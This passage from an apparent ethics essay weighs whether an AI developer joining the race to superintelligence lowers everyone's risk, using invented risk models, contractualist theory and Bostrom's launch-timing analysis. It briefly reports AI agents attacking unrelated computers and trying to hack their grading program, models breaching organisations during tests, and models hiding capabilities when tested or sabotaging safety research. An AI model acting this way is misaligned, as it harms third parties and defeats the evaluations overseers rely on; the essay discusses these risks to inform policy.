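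He has several doubts about this judgement. A fair comparison would include what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing, and the company may already have attracted too many of the people who work on AI safety. He distrusts any story in which Anthropic does the right thing at crippling commercial cost. He also thinks a time may come when it should drop out of the race, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

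Carlsmith's double-digit figure is an estimate for the world as it is, with Anthropic in the race. Premise 2 compares that world with one without Anthropic, which the figure doesn't cover.

### When does joining the race lower the risk?

The comparison needs four quantities:

- *b* is the risk of catastrophe if the developer stays out.
- *q* is the developer's chance of getting there first if it joins.
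- *a* is the risk of catastrophe if its own system comes first.
- *c* is the risk of catastrophe if a rival's system comes first, once the developer has joined the race.

If the developer joins, the total risk is *qa* + (1 − *q*)*c*. Joining lowers the risk only if this total is below *b*.

Suppose *b* is 20 percent, *a* is 10 percent and *q* is 40 percent, so the developer would halve the risk if it won the race but will probably lose. If its entry makes the others hurry a little, and their risk *c* is 22 percent instead of 20, the total risk is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 22 = 17.2 percent, and joining has made everyone safer. If they hurry more and *c* is 28 percent, the total is 4 + 16.8 = 20.8 percent, and joining has made everyone less safe. With these values of *a*, *b* and *q*, joining lowers the risk only if *c* is below about 26.7 percent.

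The reduction in risk from joining can be rewritten as *q*(*b* − *a*) + (1 − *q*)(*b* − *c*). The first term comes from the developer sometimes getting there first with a safer system, which lowers the risk by 4 percentage points in the example. The second term comes from changing what rivals do, which can lower or raise the risk. It raises the risk by 1.2 points when *c* is 22 percent and by 4.8 points when *c* is 28 percent.

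| *q* | *a* | *c* | Total risk if the developer joins | Compared with *b* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 22% | 17.2% | lower |
| 40% | 10% | 28% | 20.8% | higher |
| 10% | 10% | 22% | 20.8% | higher |
| 40% | 18% | 22% | 20.4% | higher |
| 0% | any | 15% | 15% | lower |

A developer that is unlikely to win can raise its rivals' risk only slightly before joining does harm. The limit is 6.7 points when *q* is 40 percent but 1.1 points when *q* is 10 percent. The last row shows a pure race to the top, in which the developer never wins but the risk falls because its example has made the others safer.

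These numbers are invented, and two features of the formula can make a developer's case look stronger than it is if the developer uses it carelessly. The first is that *a* has to be the risk from a system built during a race. A company that would run a 10 percent risk with unlimited time might run an 18 percent risk with a competitor two months behind, which is enough to reverse the conclusion in the example.

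The formula also assumes that only the first system built poses a risk. If other companies build their own a few months later, *a* must include the risk from those systems too. Suppose the careful developer's system carries a 10 percent risk and, if it goes well, the later systems carry another 10 percent. Then *a* is 19 percent, and with *c* at 22 percent the total is 20.8 percent. Being first lowers the risk much less unless the careful developer can also make the later systems safe or prevent them.

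### Would others build it without Anthropic?

The claim that rivals would carry on is plausible. Alberto's newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes a frontier that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate, so if Anthropic left, a very capable competitor would remain. Alberto also reports that President Trump answered Amodei's call for a slowdown by saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described the call as an attempt to curb China's development.

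Carlsmith considers the objection that a developer in a race should follow the policy it would want all the others to follow. He answers that some developers have said they will push ahead whatever others do, so one company's restraint would not influence them. He does support joint restraint.

But *b* also depends on how others would respond if Anthropic left. Its researchers, customers and investors would go elsewhere, perhaps to less careful firms, which would raise *b*. A public exit might also lower *b*. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee speaking only for himself in an interview with Rob Wiblin, said that if he could not tell whether a powerful model was dangerous, his decision about pausing would depend largely on what a pause could accomplish. The announcement might persuade governments and other companies that the danger was real, or they might laugh and carry on. If the announcement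 lowered *b* from 20 percent to 17, joining would no longer pass even in the favourable case where the total is 17.2 percent.

### How far ahead, and how safe?

Anthropic's chance of getting there first is no longer small. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) says, as a criticism, that the company is winning the race. But it is hard to be both far ahead and careful. By Amodei's account, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company had models of its Mythos class in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Amodei estimates that this delay probably used up a significant part of a lead of several months. Mathur reports that he also considers six weeks a substantial delay, because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart and Chinese models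 are generally six to twelve months behind. So a developer that spends time making *a* smaller usually makes *q* smaller too.

Events in 2026 cast doubt on how small *a* can be. That summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei warned that within six to twelve months a more capable and equally misaligned swarm might take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He also admitted that similar but less severe incidents had occurred at Anthropic. The Anadolu Agency reported in July that Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. In a letter to Congress that it later walked back, Anthropic blamed the misconfiguration and said the incidents were not evidence of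 "misaligned goals".

These incidents killed nobody and provide little direct evidence about extinction. If anything, OpenAI's being worse slightly supports the idea that *a* is below *c*. But companies that find and publish their own failures will look worse than companies that don't, so comparing disclosed incidents gives weak evidence either way. The incidents do show that a company can care about safety, employ many people to work on it, and still lose control of its agents during a test.

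Security also matters, because a less careful group that stole Anthropic's model could remove the safeguards, and the care that went into the original would count for much less. Amodei says that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and that the number is representative of the industry. It is reassuring that Anthropic looked for these issues, but they existed while it was already building some of the most capable models in the world.

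### Does a careful rival make the others safer or faster?

The best evidence for a race to the top came after Amodei's September essay. He committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei had predicted this effect, and it reached Anthropic's main rival within days. But the pledge was about inspection, and a company can admit inspectors without building more slowly.

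Amodei writes that the race to the top works better if Anthropic leads, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic is therefore encouraging others to race towards both safety and superintelligence. That might be a good trade if Anthropic's own standards fell only a little short of what is needed, but Mowshowitz rejects it because he thinks they are still badly inadequate.

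Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, listed actions by Anthropic that he thinks intensify the race, including $500 billion in deals for computing power, a team designing its own chips, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and the weaker scaling policy. Amodei replied that much of this was ordinary business that predated his call for pacing, and he defended the policy change as necessary flexibility. He also listed costly choices on the other side, including the Mythos delay, strict filters against biological weapons, support for California's AI safety law SB 53, and a refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control. He thinks these far outweigh Calvin's examples.

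Neither list settles the matter, because *c* depends on how competitors responded, and both men mostly describe what Anthropic did. A delay that costs Anthropic money may have no effect on OpenAI. A large chip order from Anthropic may push OpenAI to place a larger one, or OpenAI might have placed the larger order anyway. Karpf thinks commercial incentives overwhelm good intentions. He points out that Anthropic is preparing to go public and telling investors about a potential $30 trillion market, and he calls an unregulated race for customers and investors "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes".

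*Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express summarises a preprint from the university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The preprint gives a formal model of a race between two players, whose behaviour depends on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, how bad losing control would be, and uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. Under some conditions both players race, and under others the leader pauses while the laggard sprints. The laggard stops sprinting when it comes to see catastrophe as worse. If the model is right, Anthropic lowers *c* mainly by convincing rivals that the danger is real, and raises it whenever it makes winning look more valuable. It has done both, since the same executives publish warnings about catastrophe and forecasts of enormous revenue.

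Amodei's "side-by-side experiment" compares Anthropic with OpenAI, which bears on whether *a* is smaller than *c* but not on whether *c* is larger than *b*. Testing the second would require comparing today's OpenAI with an OpenAI that had never competed with Anthropic. Critics who think that Anthropic's entry raised the risk lack this comparison too. In the example, the answer depends on whether joining the race adds more or less than 6.7 points to the rivals' risk, and nobody can currently measure that.

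The strategy may not require being in front. Calvin's list includes an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place", but Amodei acknowledges in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that is not leading. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason to stay second, or level with the leader, and so avoid some of the acceleration. Comparing Anthropic as it is only with a world in which it does not exist leaves out that option.

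## Compared with what must everyone's risk be lower?

A company's claim to lower everyone's risk depends on the *baseline*, the situation with which it compares its act. Developers usually choose a world in which they stay out and their rivals carry on. This is a natural choice, since a company controls only its own conduct. But if its rivals choose the same baseline, several companies can each truthfully claim to make everyone safer while together they put everyone in greater danger.

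Suppose that only two companies, Alpha and Beta, could build superintelligence, and that the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone depends on which of them do:

| Who builds | Risk to each person |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2% |
| Alpha alone | 20% |
| Beta alone | 20% |
| Both | 18% |

Some risk remains if neither builds, because weaker AI systems and other technologies could still cause a catastrophe. The risk is slightly lower with two builders than with one because each publishes safety methods that the other uses. These numbers are invented, like those in the formula for a single developer, and they favor the developers because each company makes its rival's system safer.

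Alpha can truthfully say that, with Beta in the race, its own participation lowers each person's risk from 20 percent to 18, and Beta can say the same with Alpha in the race. But if both stopped, each person's risk would fall from 18 percent to 2. So although each company lowers the risk by 2 points when the other is racing, together they raise it by 16.

In economists' terms, having both companies build is an ex ante Pareto improvement on having only one build, since everyone's prospects are better. Having neither build is an ex ante Pareto improvement on either of those options.

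### Who can use the argument?

The company that builds first cannot claim to lower everyone's risk unless it is very sure that the other would have built anyway. If Alpha starts while Beta is doing nothing, it raises the risk from 2 percent to 20. Let *p* be the chance that Beta will build whatever Alpha does. If Alpha stays out, the risk is 2 + 18*p* percent. If Alpha builds, it is 20 − 2*p* percent. Building therefore lowers the risk only if *p* is above 90 percent. When Beta is 80 percent likely to build, Alpha's entry raises the risk from 16.4 percent to 18.4.

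The threshold is so high because Alpha's entry lowers the risk by only 2 points if Beta was going to build, but raises it by 18 if Beta was going to stay out. "They would probably build it anyway" is therefore a much weaker defence than it sounds. The prediction can also be self-fulfilling. If each company is 95 percent sure that the other will build, both will build, and each will conclude that it was right about the other.

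Once both companies are building, the argument gives neither a reason to stop, because stopping alone would raise the risk from 18 percent to 20 percent. This is true even of a company that started the race without any justification. If Alpha recklessly went first and frightened Beta into joining, Alpha can now correctly say that everyone would be in more danger if it withdrew. Alpha is like a man who carelessly starts a fire that will spread if he walks away. He should stay and fight it, but the fire is still his fault, and he has a stronger duty than anyone else to put it out.

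If Alpha withdrew, Beta might also withdraw. If the chance of that is *r*, the risk after Alpha withdraws is 20 − 18*r* percent. This is lower than the 18 percent risk if Alpha stays, provided *r* is more than one in nine. So even once both companies have joined the race, staying lowers the risk only if the chance that Beta would carry on alone is more than eight in nine.

### Acts or principles?

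The ex ante view doesn't specify which alternative to compare a person's prospects with. Under Scanlon's theory, we test principles rather than single acts, which gives part of the answer. In Steuwer's formulation, we compare the largest complaint against a principle with the complaints people could make against the alternatives. One alternative to a principle that lets Alpha and Beta build is one that forbids both, which would leave each person with a 2 percent risk. So a person facing an 18 percent risk can complain about the extra 16 points, even though neither company could have removed them alone.

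Alpha may protest that it cannot choose what Beta does. Several philosophers share this worry about testing principles. In *Maxim and Principle Contractualism*, Salomon (2024) describes Vindictive World, where poverty would end if comfortable people customarily gave to poverty relief. But this isn't customary, and the people who run the underfunded charities are so bitter about it that they do more harm than good with any money they get. A principle requiring comfortable people to give would be excellent if everyone accepted it, so nobody could reasonably reject it, and Scanlon's theory seems to require each comfortable person to give money to a harmful charity. Salomon calls this the ideal world problem. He agrees with the philosopher Abelard Podgorski that it threatens any theory that determines what people should do by imagining worlds that differ from ours in more than what is up to them.

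For Alpha, the ideal world is one in which neither company builds dangerous AI. But if Beta is building it anyway, a principle that would be best if both companies followed it may require Alpha to make everyone less safe.

Hanoch Sheinman has proposed one solution, *act contractualism*, on which an agent must do something if someone could reasonably reject the agent's not doing it. If Alpha stays out while Beta builds, everyone faces 2 more percentage points of risk than if Alpha also builds, and Alpha has no reason for staying out that could outweigh this. Act contractualism therefore requires Alpha to build, rather than merely permitting it, and requires Beta to build for the same reason. Everyone ends up with an 18 percent risk, and on this view neither company has wronged anybody.

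Salomon rejects act contractualism for a different reason, which is that it ignores what happens when someone acts the same way repeatedly. Suppose he misses a coffee date to hear a lecture. Doing this once doesn't harm his friend, who was going to work in the café anyway, but if he made a habit of it, the friend would come to feel unimportant. Salomon therefore proposes *maxim contractualism*, which tests the personal policies, or maxims, that an agent might follow over time. To test a maxim, we ask what would happen if the agent followed it while everyone else behaved as they actually do.

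This solves the problem of the harmful charities, because no one has to adopt a policy of funding them. But it doesn't help people who live with the race between Alpha and Beta. If Alpha holds Beta's conduct fixed, staying out leaves everyone at a 20 percent risk and building leaves them at 18 percent. The same is true for Beta, so both must build.

Salein (2025), in *Leaving Principle Contractualism Behind?*, identifies the general fault, which is that maxim contractualism overlooks harm that people do together. Salomon had considered someone who drops litter in a town where nobody else does. One piece of litter makes no real difference, but he thought the litterer would be unfair to everyone else by enjoying clean streets without helping to keep them clean. Salein changes the case so that the wind carries all the litter from fortunate neighbourhoods into poorer ones. The fortunate residents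 now don't benefit from the custom of not littering, so they aren't taking advantage of anyone's effort. Littering still seems wrong, because if all of them did it, the poorer neighbourhoods would be filthy.

AI development is a harder case for maxim contractualism than litter. Each litterer adds a little to the harm, but Alpha and Beta each reduce harm, given what the other does, so adding up their separate effects doesn't show what they do to people together.

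Salein also proposes a more general account of unfairness, on which people act unfairly if, given their own commitments, they could not allow others to act as they do. A company that builds because it trusts its own judgement that it is the safest may be acting unfairly in this sense. It is committed to preventing a catastrophe, so it could hardly allow every other company to build for the same reason. Salein points out that a maxim contractualist cannot make this objection, because a maxim regulates only one agent's behaviour and implies nothing about what others may do.

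Salein concludes that contractualists should not abandon principles too quickly. But Salomon's problem remains, so contractualists have to test any principle for AI developers in a world where some developers ignore it.

### Three principles for developers

Consider three principles that a society might adopt:

- **The marginal principle.** A developer may build whenever that lowers the risk, given what others are doing.
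- **The ceiling principle.** A developer may never build if the total risk would then be above a fixed level, say 5 percent.
- **The joint-restraint principle.** A developer may build only if that lowers the risk given what others are doing and it is working for joint restraint, and it must stop when the others will.

Suppose Alpha and Beta are already building, and the figures are as before. Each might follow the principle, or Beta might race regardless. Each might also think itself the safest and expect that taking part will lower the risk to 18 percent, when the race actually raises it to 24 percent. At least one of them must be mistaken, since they can't both be the safest.

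| Principle | Both follow it | Beta races regardless | Both follow it, but each overrates its own care | Beta races and Alpha overrates its own care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 18% | 18% | 24% | 24% |
| Ceiling | 2% | 20% | 2% | 20% |
| Joint restraint | 2% | 18% | 2% | 24% |

The strongest complaint against the marginal principle comes from everyone, and it arises when both companies follow it faithfully. They face an 18 percent risk under this principle but only 2 percent under either of the others. If the companies overrate their own care, the gap grows to 22 points. The companies could object that they would lose a great deal of business by stopping, but nobody's lost profits are as bad as a 16-point increase in someone's chance of being killed. (People who hope that advanced AI will cure them have a more serious objection to stopping, but it doesn't favour the marginal principle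 in particular, since they too would die in the catastrophe.)

If nobody had started building, companies that followed the marginal principle might never start, and the risk would stay at 2 percent. Two companies that follow the principle could therefore end up with either the best outcome for them or a much worse one, and the principle gives them no way to get from the worse one to the better.

The ceiling principle works well when both companies follow it, and it tolerates moderate errors. A company that mistakes a 24 percent risk for 18 percent will still stay out, because both figures are far above the limit. It would take a much larger error, such as mistaking 24 percent for 4, to make the company build. The complaint against the principle arises when Beta ignores it. Alpha must still stay out, so everyone faces a 20 percent risk instead of 18. This is the ideal world problem on a small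 scale. The problem is larger if Alpha's participation would have cut the risk from 20 percent to 8. People could then complain that Alpha kept itself free of wrongdoing by leaving each of them with 12 percentage points more risk.

The joint-restraint principle does as well as the ceiling principle when both companies follow it, and as well as the marginal principle when Beta refuses. It does worse than the ceiling principle only when Beta refuses and Alpha misjudges its own effect. If Beta refuses and Alpha is right, it saves 2 points compared with the ceiling principle. With these figures, the ceiling principle is better if developers misjudge their own effect more than one time in three.

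Salomon gives a reason to doubt that conditional principles can pass Scanlon's test. He imagines amending the principle that comfortable people must give to relieve poverty, so that it forbids giving where giving isn't customary. He argues that the poor could reject the amended principle because poverty would end if everyone accepted the original. The marginal principle has the same defect, since companies that all accept it can remain stuck in a race. But if every company accepts the joint-restraint principle, none refuses to stop, so the condition for building never holds for long. People who would do best under a general ban then have no complaint, because they get what the ban would have given them.

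This depends on companies acting to bring the restraint about. If "working for joint restraint" meant little more than signing an open letter, each company could wait indefinitely for the other to stop. It has to mean at least publicly offering to stop, on stated terms that others can check. If Alpha offers to stop when Beta does, the risk stays at 18 percent if Beta refuses and falls by 16 points if Beta accepts. An offer with a one in eight chance of success therefore lowers everyone's risk by 2 points, as much as Alpha does by being in the race. A company that builds to make people safer but never makes such an offer is neglecting something at least as useful.

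Anthropic's scaling policy includes no promise to stop if careless competitors would agree to stop too, though that is when a joint halt would do the most good.

### Rivals who would race regardless

Whether Beta would refuse is therefore crucial. Carlsmith, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, considers the view that the AI race resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each participant does better by racing, whatever the others do, but all would prefer that nobody raced. The example of Alpha and Beta is not a prisoner's dilemma if the companies care only about risk, because if Beta stays out, Alpha does best by staying out too.

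The dilemma appears when the companies also want the market. Suppose each would accept 20 extra points of risk to have the whole market and 10 to have half. If Beta stays out, Alpha will build, since it gains the whole market for only 18 extra points of risk. If Beta builds, Alpha will build too, since it gains half the market and lowers the risk by 2 points. So both build, although each would rather have no market and a 2 percent risk. This suggests testing a developer's sincerity by seeing whether it stops when the others offer to. A company that builds only because others would should be relieved by the offer, so one that keeps going must be weighing something besides people's safety.

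Some decision theorists think a participant in such a race should follow the policy it wants everyone to follow, because people who reason alike make correlated choices, so if one decides to stop, the others probably will too. In these terms, Carlsmith's point about rivals who would push ahead regardless is that their choices aren't suitably correlated with Anthropic's. He notes that some decision theories might imply that a company should follow the policy these rivals would adopt if their views were better, but he finds that less natural.

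The reply is a good argument against stopping alone, but it gives no reason to continue if rivals would stop too. It also depends on what rivals would do, which is not settled. A chief executive who says publicly that nothing will slow the company down may be trying to discourage competitors, and may behave differently when offered a deal that others will keep.

However, if a third company joined and refused ever to stop, the joint-restraint principle would allow Alpha and Beta to build indefinitely, because one builder is enough to bring the risk to 20 percent in the example. The strongest complaint people could make against the principle is that it lets the most reckless company on earth decide what everyone else may do to them. Contractualists can weaken this complaint by requiring developers to support laws and treaties that would make the refuser stop. Carlsmith includes enforcement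 in what he calls capability restraint, and warns that it could make other dangers worse, such as extreme concentrations of power. If enforcement raised the background risk from 2 percent to 7, people would still be much safer than at 18.

Carlsmith suggests that if Anthropic left the race on its own, it could turn to advocacy or publish safety research. The joint-restraint principle already allows for such an exit, because it permits a company to build alongside a reckless rival only while doing so lowers the risk. If the company's presence starts to raise the risk, it has to withdraw, even if its rivals do not.

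### Training, internal use and release

Frick's decomposition test requires a risky plan to be justifiable to each person at every stage. Building an AI system takes months and involves many decisions, so an ex ante contractualist who accepts the test has to apply it to each decision. The test rules out the lottery for medical experiments because the draw reveals who will die. An extinction risk will kill either everyone or no one, so no stage reveals that some people will die and others won't. But developers do learn how dangerous their system is and how their rivals have reacted.

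Suppose Beta is already building, so that the risk is 20 percent if Alpha stays out. Alpha could train a system and test it before deciding whether to release it. The tests have an even chance of going well. If they do, releasing the system would bring the total risk to 10 percent. If they go badly, releasing it would bring the risk to 34 percent, while shelving it would leave the risk at 20 percent. If Alpha shelves the system after bad results, the risk at the start of training is 15 percent, the average of 10 and 20. If Alpha releases it whatever the tests show, the risk is 22 percent, the average of 10 and 34.

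The decomposition test requires stopping after bad results, and with AI this helps everyone from the start. In the lottery, however, freeing the chosen subjects deprived every citizen of better prospects. The test is therefore easier to accept for AI than for the cases that gave rise to it.

But being able to stop training later is not enough to justify Alpha in starting. Salomon discusses a doctor who can cure a patient's headache on Monday with a strong drug. The drug will kill the patient unless she gives a second one on Tuesday, which she knows she will be too lazy to do. Without treatment, the headache would pass in five hours. Possibilists say she should give the first drug, because she is able to give both. Actualists say she should not, because the patient would die. Salomon thinks a maxim contractualist could take either side. An ex ante contractualist has good reason to side with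 the actualists, since the patient's prospects on Monday already include the doctor's laziness on Tuesday.

In the same way, people's prospects when Alpha starts training depend on whether it will shelve a dangerous system. With these figures, Alpha's training lowers the risk only if Alpha is more than about 29 percent likely to shelve the system after bad results. That threshold is low, but a company that had spent billions of dollars on a system and had a rival close behind might not meet it. Carlsmith's doubt about whether Anthropic would drop out at the right time therefore bears on whether the company may train its next system now, as well as on what it should do later.

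Alpha's tests must also be informative. Häggström (2025) argues in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that current testing cannot establish that a system is safe. No finite number of tests covers every situation a model will meet, and a model that realises it is being tested may hide what it can do. Developers can rely on the results only if they already know that the model isn't deceiving them, which is part of what they wanted to find out. If a dangerous system would pass the tests, Alpha would release it believing it was safe, and the risk at the start of training would be 22 percent after all.

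After training a system and before releasing it, a company usually uses it on its own projects, including research on the next system. People outside the company may not know it exists. Yet a system that could copy itself to other computers, or sabotage the safety research it was helping with, could do either before any customer used it. A developer that tests carefully before release but allows free use inside the company has therefore skipped a stage at which it owes everyone a justification. The relevant comparison at that stage is between using the system internally and locking it away, so promising not to sell it doesn't justify using it.

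The baseline also shifts as a project goes on. Suppose news of Alpha's training run makes Beta hurry, so that the risk from Beta alone rises from 20 percent to 24. When Alpha is ready to release its system, it calculates that doing so would make the total risk 22 percent. Release would lower everyone's risk by 2 percentage points compared with shelving the system, so Alpha may go ahead at this stage. But the project as a whole has raised everyone's risk by 2 points. If Alpha could have foreseen Beta's reaction, starting the project was unjustifiable, so the decomposition test has to cover the first decision as well as the last.

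### Many small risks

A company that passes the test at every stage of one project will soon start another. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested that each of us has a "Faust parameter", the highest chance of human extinction we would accept in return for continued AI development. He puts his own at 2 percent, because other things threaten humanity too and AI might save us from them. Häggström gives no figure for himself but says his parameter is far below the current risk, which he thinks is in double digits.

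Häggström warns against using such a figure to approve individual releases. If 2 percent is acceptable for one model, it is presumably acceptable for the next, and for each new model from every other company. After a few dozen releases, he writes, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. If each release carries a separate 2 percent risk, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98 to the power *n*. Ten releases carry a combined risk of 18.3 percent, about the same as the race between Alpha and Beta. With 35 releases, the combined risk passes 50 percent.

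This is no objection to Aaronson, whose 2 percent covers AI development as a whole. The argument also assumes that the risks are independent. If they all depend on one unknown fact, such as whether advanced systems tend to turn against their makers, then each safe release is some evidence that the next will be safe, and the total risk grows more slowly. But developers release more capable models each time, so the danger from each might grow. Neither point justifies treating every release as if it were the only one.

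To keep the total risk from 35 independent releases at 2 percent, each release could carry a risk of only about 1 in 1,700. Companies would also have to agree on how to divide the total, since a limit that each applies to itself would not be enough. Suppose five companies make seven releases each, and every release carries a 2 percent risk. A company that asks Salomon's question, what would happen if I did this over time, finds a total risk of about 13 percent from its own releases. Everyone actually faces a risk of more than 50 percent, which the company finds only by asking Salein's question, what would happen if all of us did it.

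The preemptive argument can hide the same accumulation of risk. Suppose that in each of 35 rounds of releases, each person's risk is 2.2 percent if Alpha stays out and 2 percent if it takes part. Alpha can justify each release by the marginal principle, but over all 35 rounds each person's risk is still 51 percent, compared with 54 percent if Alpha had stayed out.

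## Does everyone gain, and by whose estimate?

A developer who claims to lower everyone's risk has to show that each person gains, so a gain on average isn't enough. Jeb can object to the flights over his farm no matter how much the average person gains from flying. The race between Alpha and Beta avoided this problem because the only thing at stake for each person was their chance of dying in a catastrophe that would kill everyone or no one. But superintelligence might also cure diseases and slow ageing, and someone with terminal cancer has far more to gain from an early cure than a healthy child does.

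### Bostrom's surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that living people could gain from superintelligence even if it were very dangerous. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who will die of it without a risky operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and without radical change everyone now alive will die within decades.

His simplest model compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. Without superintelligence, the average living person has about 40 years left, which is life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30), rounded. With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at about 0.07 percent, the rate for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. Someone who faced that risk every year would live another 1,400 years on average.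 If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, so *x* must be below about 97 percent.

This result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average person's life, building it would raise life expectancy only if (1 − *x*) × 60 were more than 40, which means a risk below 33 percent.

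Bostrom's model doesn't include a rival developer. In the preemptive argument, a rival builds if the developer doesn't, and people would get the new medicine from the rival's system, so the benefits cancel out of the comparison. If joining the race cuts the risk from 20 percent to 17.2, everyone's life expectancy rises by 2.8 percent of 1,400 years, or about 39 years, whatever their age. Bostrom's argument therefore gives little support to a company that is sure a rival would build at the same time.

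The argument matters much more for the proposal that every company should stop. If Alpha and Beta race, each person has an 82 percent chance of living another 1,400 years, an average of 1,148 years. If neither ever builds, each person has a 98 percent chance of surviving the background risks, but lives only about 39 more years on average. By this measure, a permanent halt would be much worse for everyone than the race, even though it cuts the risk of catastrophe by 16 percentage points. Someone who favours joint restraint therefore has to defend a temporary pause or reject Bostrom's way of measuring people's prospects.

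### The child and the eighty-year-old

Forty years is the average remaining lifespan, but a ten-year-old may have 70 years left and an eighty-year-old 8. The table shows the highest extinction risk at which building superintelligence still improves each person's prospects, compared with never building it. Bostrom gives the first two figures for the average person, and the others come from applying his formulas.

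| Assumption | Ten-year-old | Average person | Eighty-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy rises to 1,400 years | 95% | 97% | 99.4% |
| Each person gains 20 years | 22% | 33% | 71% |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% a year | 31% | 44% | 80% |
| 1,400 years, discounted, with risk aversion | 24% | 35% | 70% |

*Discounting* means giving a year of life less weight the further off it is. At 3 percent a year, the average person's remaining 40 years are worth about 18 undiscounted years, and 1,400 years are worth only about 33. Most people would also rather add ten years to a life of 30 years than to one of 1,390, and risk aversion reflects this preference. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. His medium setting for risk aversion comes from studies in health economics.

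He also estimates that if life after superintelligence were twice as good as life now, the average person's limit with discounting would rise from 44 percent to 72 percent. When the improvement is large enough, discounting becomes a reason to hurry, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

In every row except the first, building would be good for the old and bad for the young across a wide range of risks. Suppose the risk is 30 percent and superintelligence would add 20 years to each life. Building then gives the average person 42 expected remaining years instead of 40. The eighty-year-old gets 19.6 instead of 8, but the ten-year-old gets 63 instead of 70. Building is therefore not an ex ante Pareto improvement, although people gain on average.

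That alone does not make building wrong, because contractualists also have to consider complaints against not building. The eighty-year-old loses 11.6 expected years if nobody builds, while the child loses 7 if somebody does. If years are the right measure, the eighty-year-old has the stronger complaint.

Years of life may not be the right measure. A child killed at ten has missed most of what a life normally contains, while an eighty-year-old has already had it. Bostrom considers a view like this, which he calls "full cup", on which it is bad to die before about seventy but not much better to live far beyond it. He rejects it because old age now usually brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

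The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show that their complaints are as strong as a child's. Bostrom also finds it plausible that people are better off the longer their whole lives are, and that we should give extra weight to people whose lives would otherwise be short. A catastrophe would leave the ten-year-old with the shortest life, so on that view a contractualist could reasonably give the child's seven lost years more weight than the eighty-year-old's 11.6.

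Bostrom concedes that the best time to launch superintelligence is not the same for everyone. Other things equal, people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier date than people who are comfortable and secure. He thinks society should hurry more if it gives priority to the worse off. A developer cannot assume that its own staff, who are mostly neither old nor poor, have the same interests as everyone else.

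### Who can afford to wait?

In his later models, Bostrom allows developers to delay a launch while researchers make the system safer. Another year of safety work lowers the risk of catastrophe, but a person may die in the meantime and miss a launch that would have gone well. If the risk is 10 percent and researchers can remove a fifth of it each year, waiting a year cuts the risk by about 2 percentage points. The average person in his model has a 2.5 percent chance of dying during that year, and the launch would have succeeded nine times out of ten, so waiting gives them about a 2.25 percent chance of missing a successful launch. Because this is larger than the reduction in risk, the average person should stop waiting once the risk is down to 10 percent.

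Suppose the risk starts at 18 percent, as it does when Alpha and Beta race, and falls by a fifth each year. On Bostrom's formula, the average person does best if both companies wait 2.7 years, by which time the risk is just under 10 percent. The ten-year-old does best with a wait of 5.1 years, and the eighty-year-old with an immediate launch. The eighty-year-old would accept any risk up to about 36 percent rather than wait.

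The formula understates how long the child should wait, because it assumes that a person's chance of dying stays the same every year. Someone with 70 years left is assigned a yearly risk of one in 70, but a ten-year-old in a rich country has a risk of roughly one in 10,000. Such a child loses almost nothing by waiting several years, so the conflict between generations is sharper than these dates suggest.

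Bostrom finds that long delays are best only when the initial risk is very high and safety improves at a moderate rate. If safety improves quickly, developers soon finish the safety work, and if it hardly improves, people gain little by waiting. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. He therefore advises developers to move quickly towards the capability and be ready to pause before using it fully, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly designed pause could push the work towards less scrupulous developers, and that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

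For a contractualist, the hardest case is someone who cannot wait. Suppose a patient will die within a year unless superintelligence provides a cure. If the companies launch now, the patient has an 82 percent chance of survival. If they wait 2.7 years, the patient has none. Each healthy person gains at most about 8 percentage points of safety from the delay, so the patient has about ten times as much at stake. By Frick's reasoning for rescuing the trapped miner, the companies should launch immediately for the sake of one dying patient, even though eight billion people would each have to accept up to about 8 percentage points more risk of death.

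Few people would accept this. One reply is that Bostrom's model lowers everyone's mortality the moment a launch succeeds, which exaggerates what superintelligence could do for someone with months to live. That is true, but the reply would not help if the cure were quick. Frick could also appeal to overall well-being, as he does when a thousand people work in the mine.

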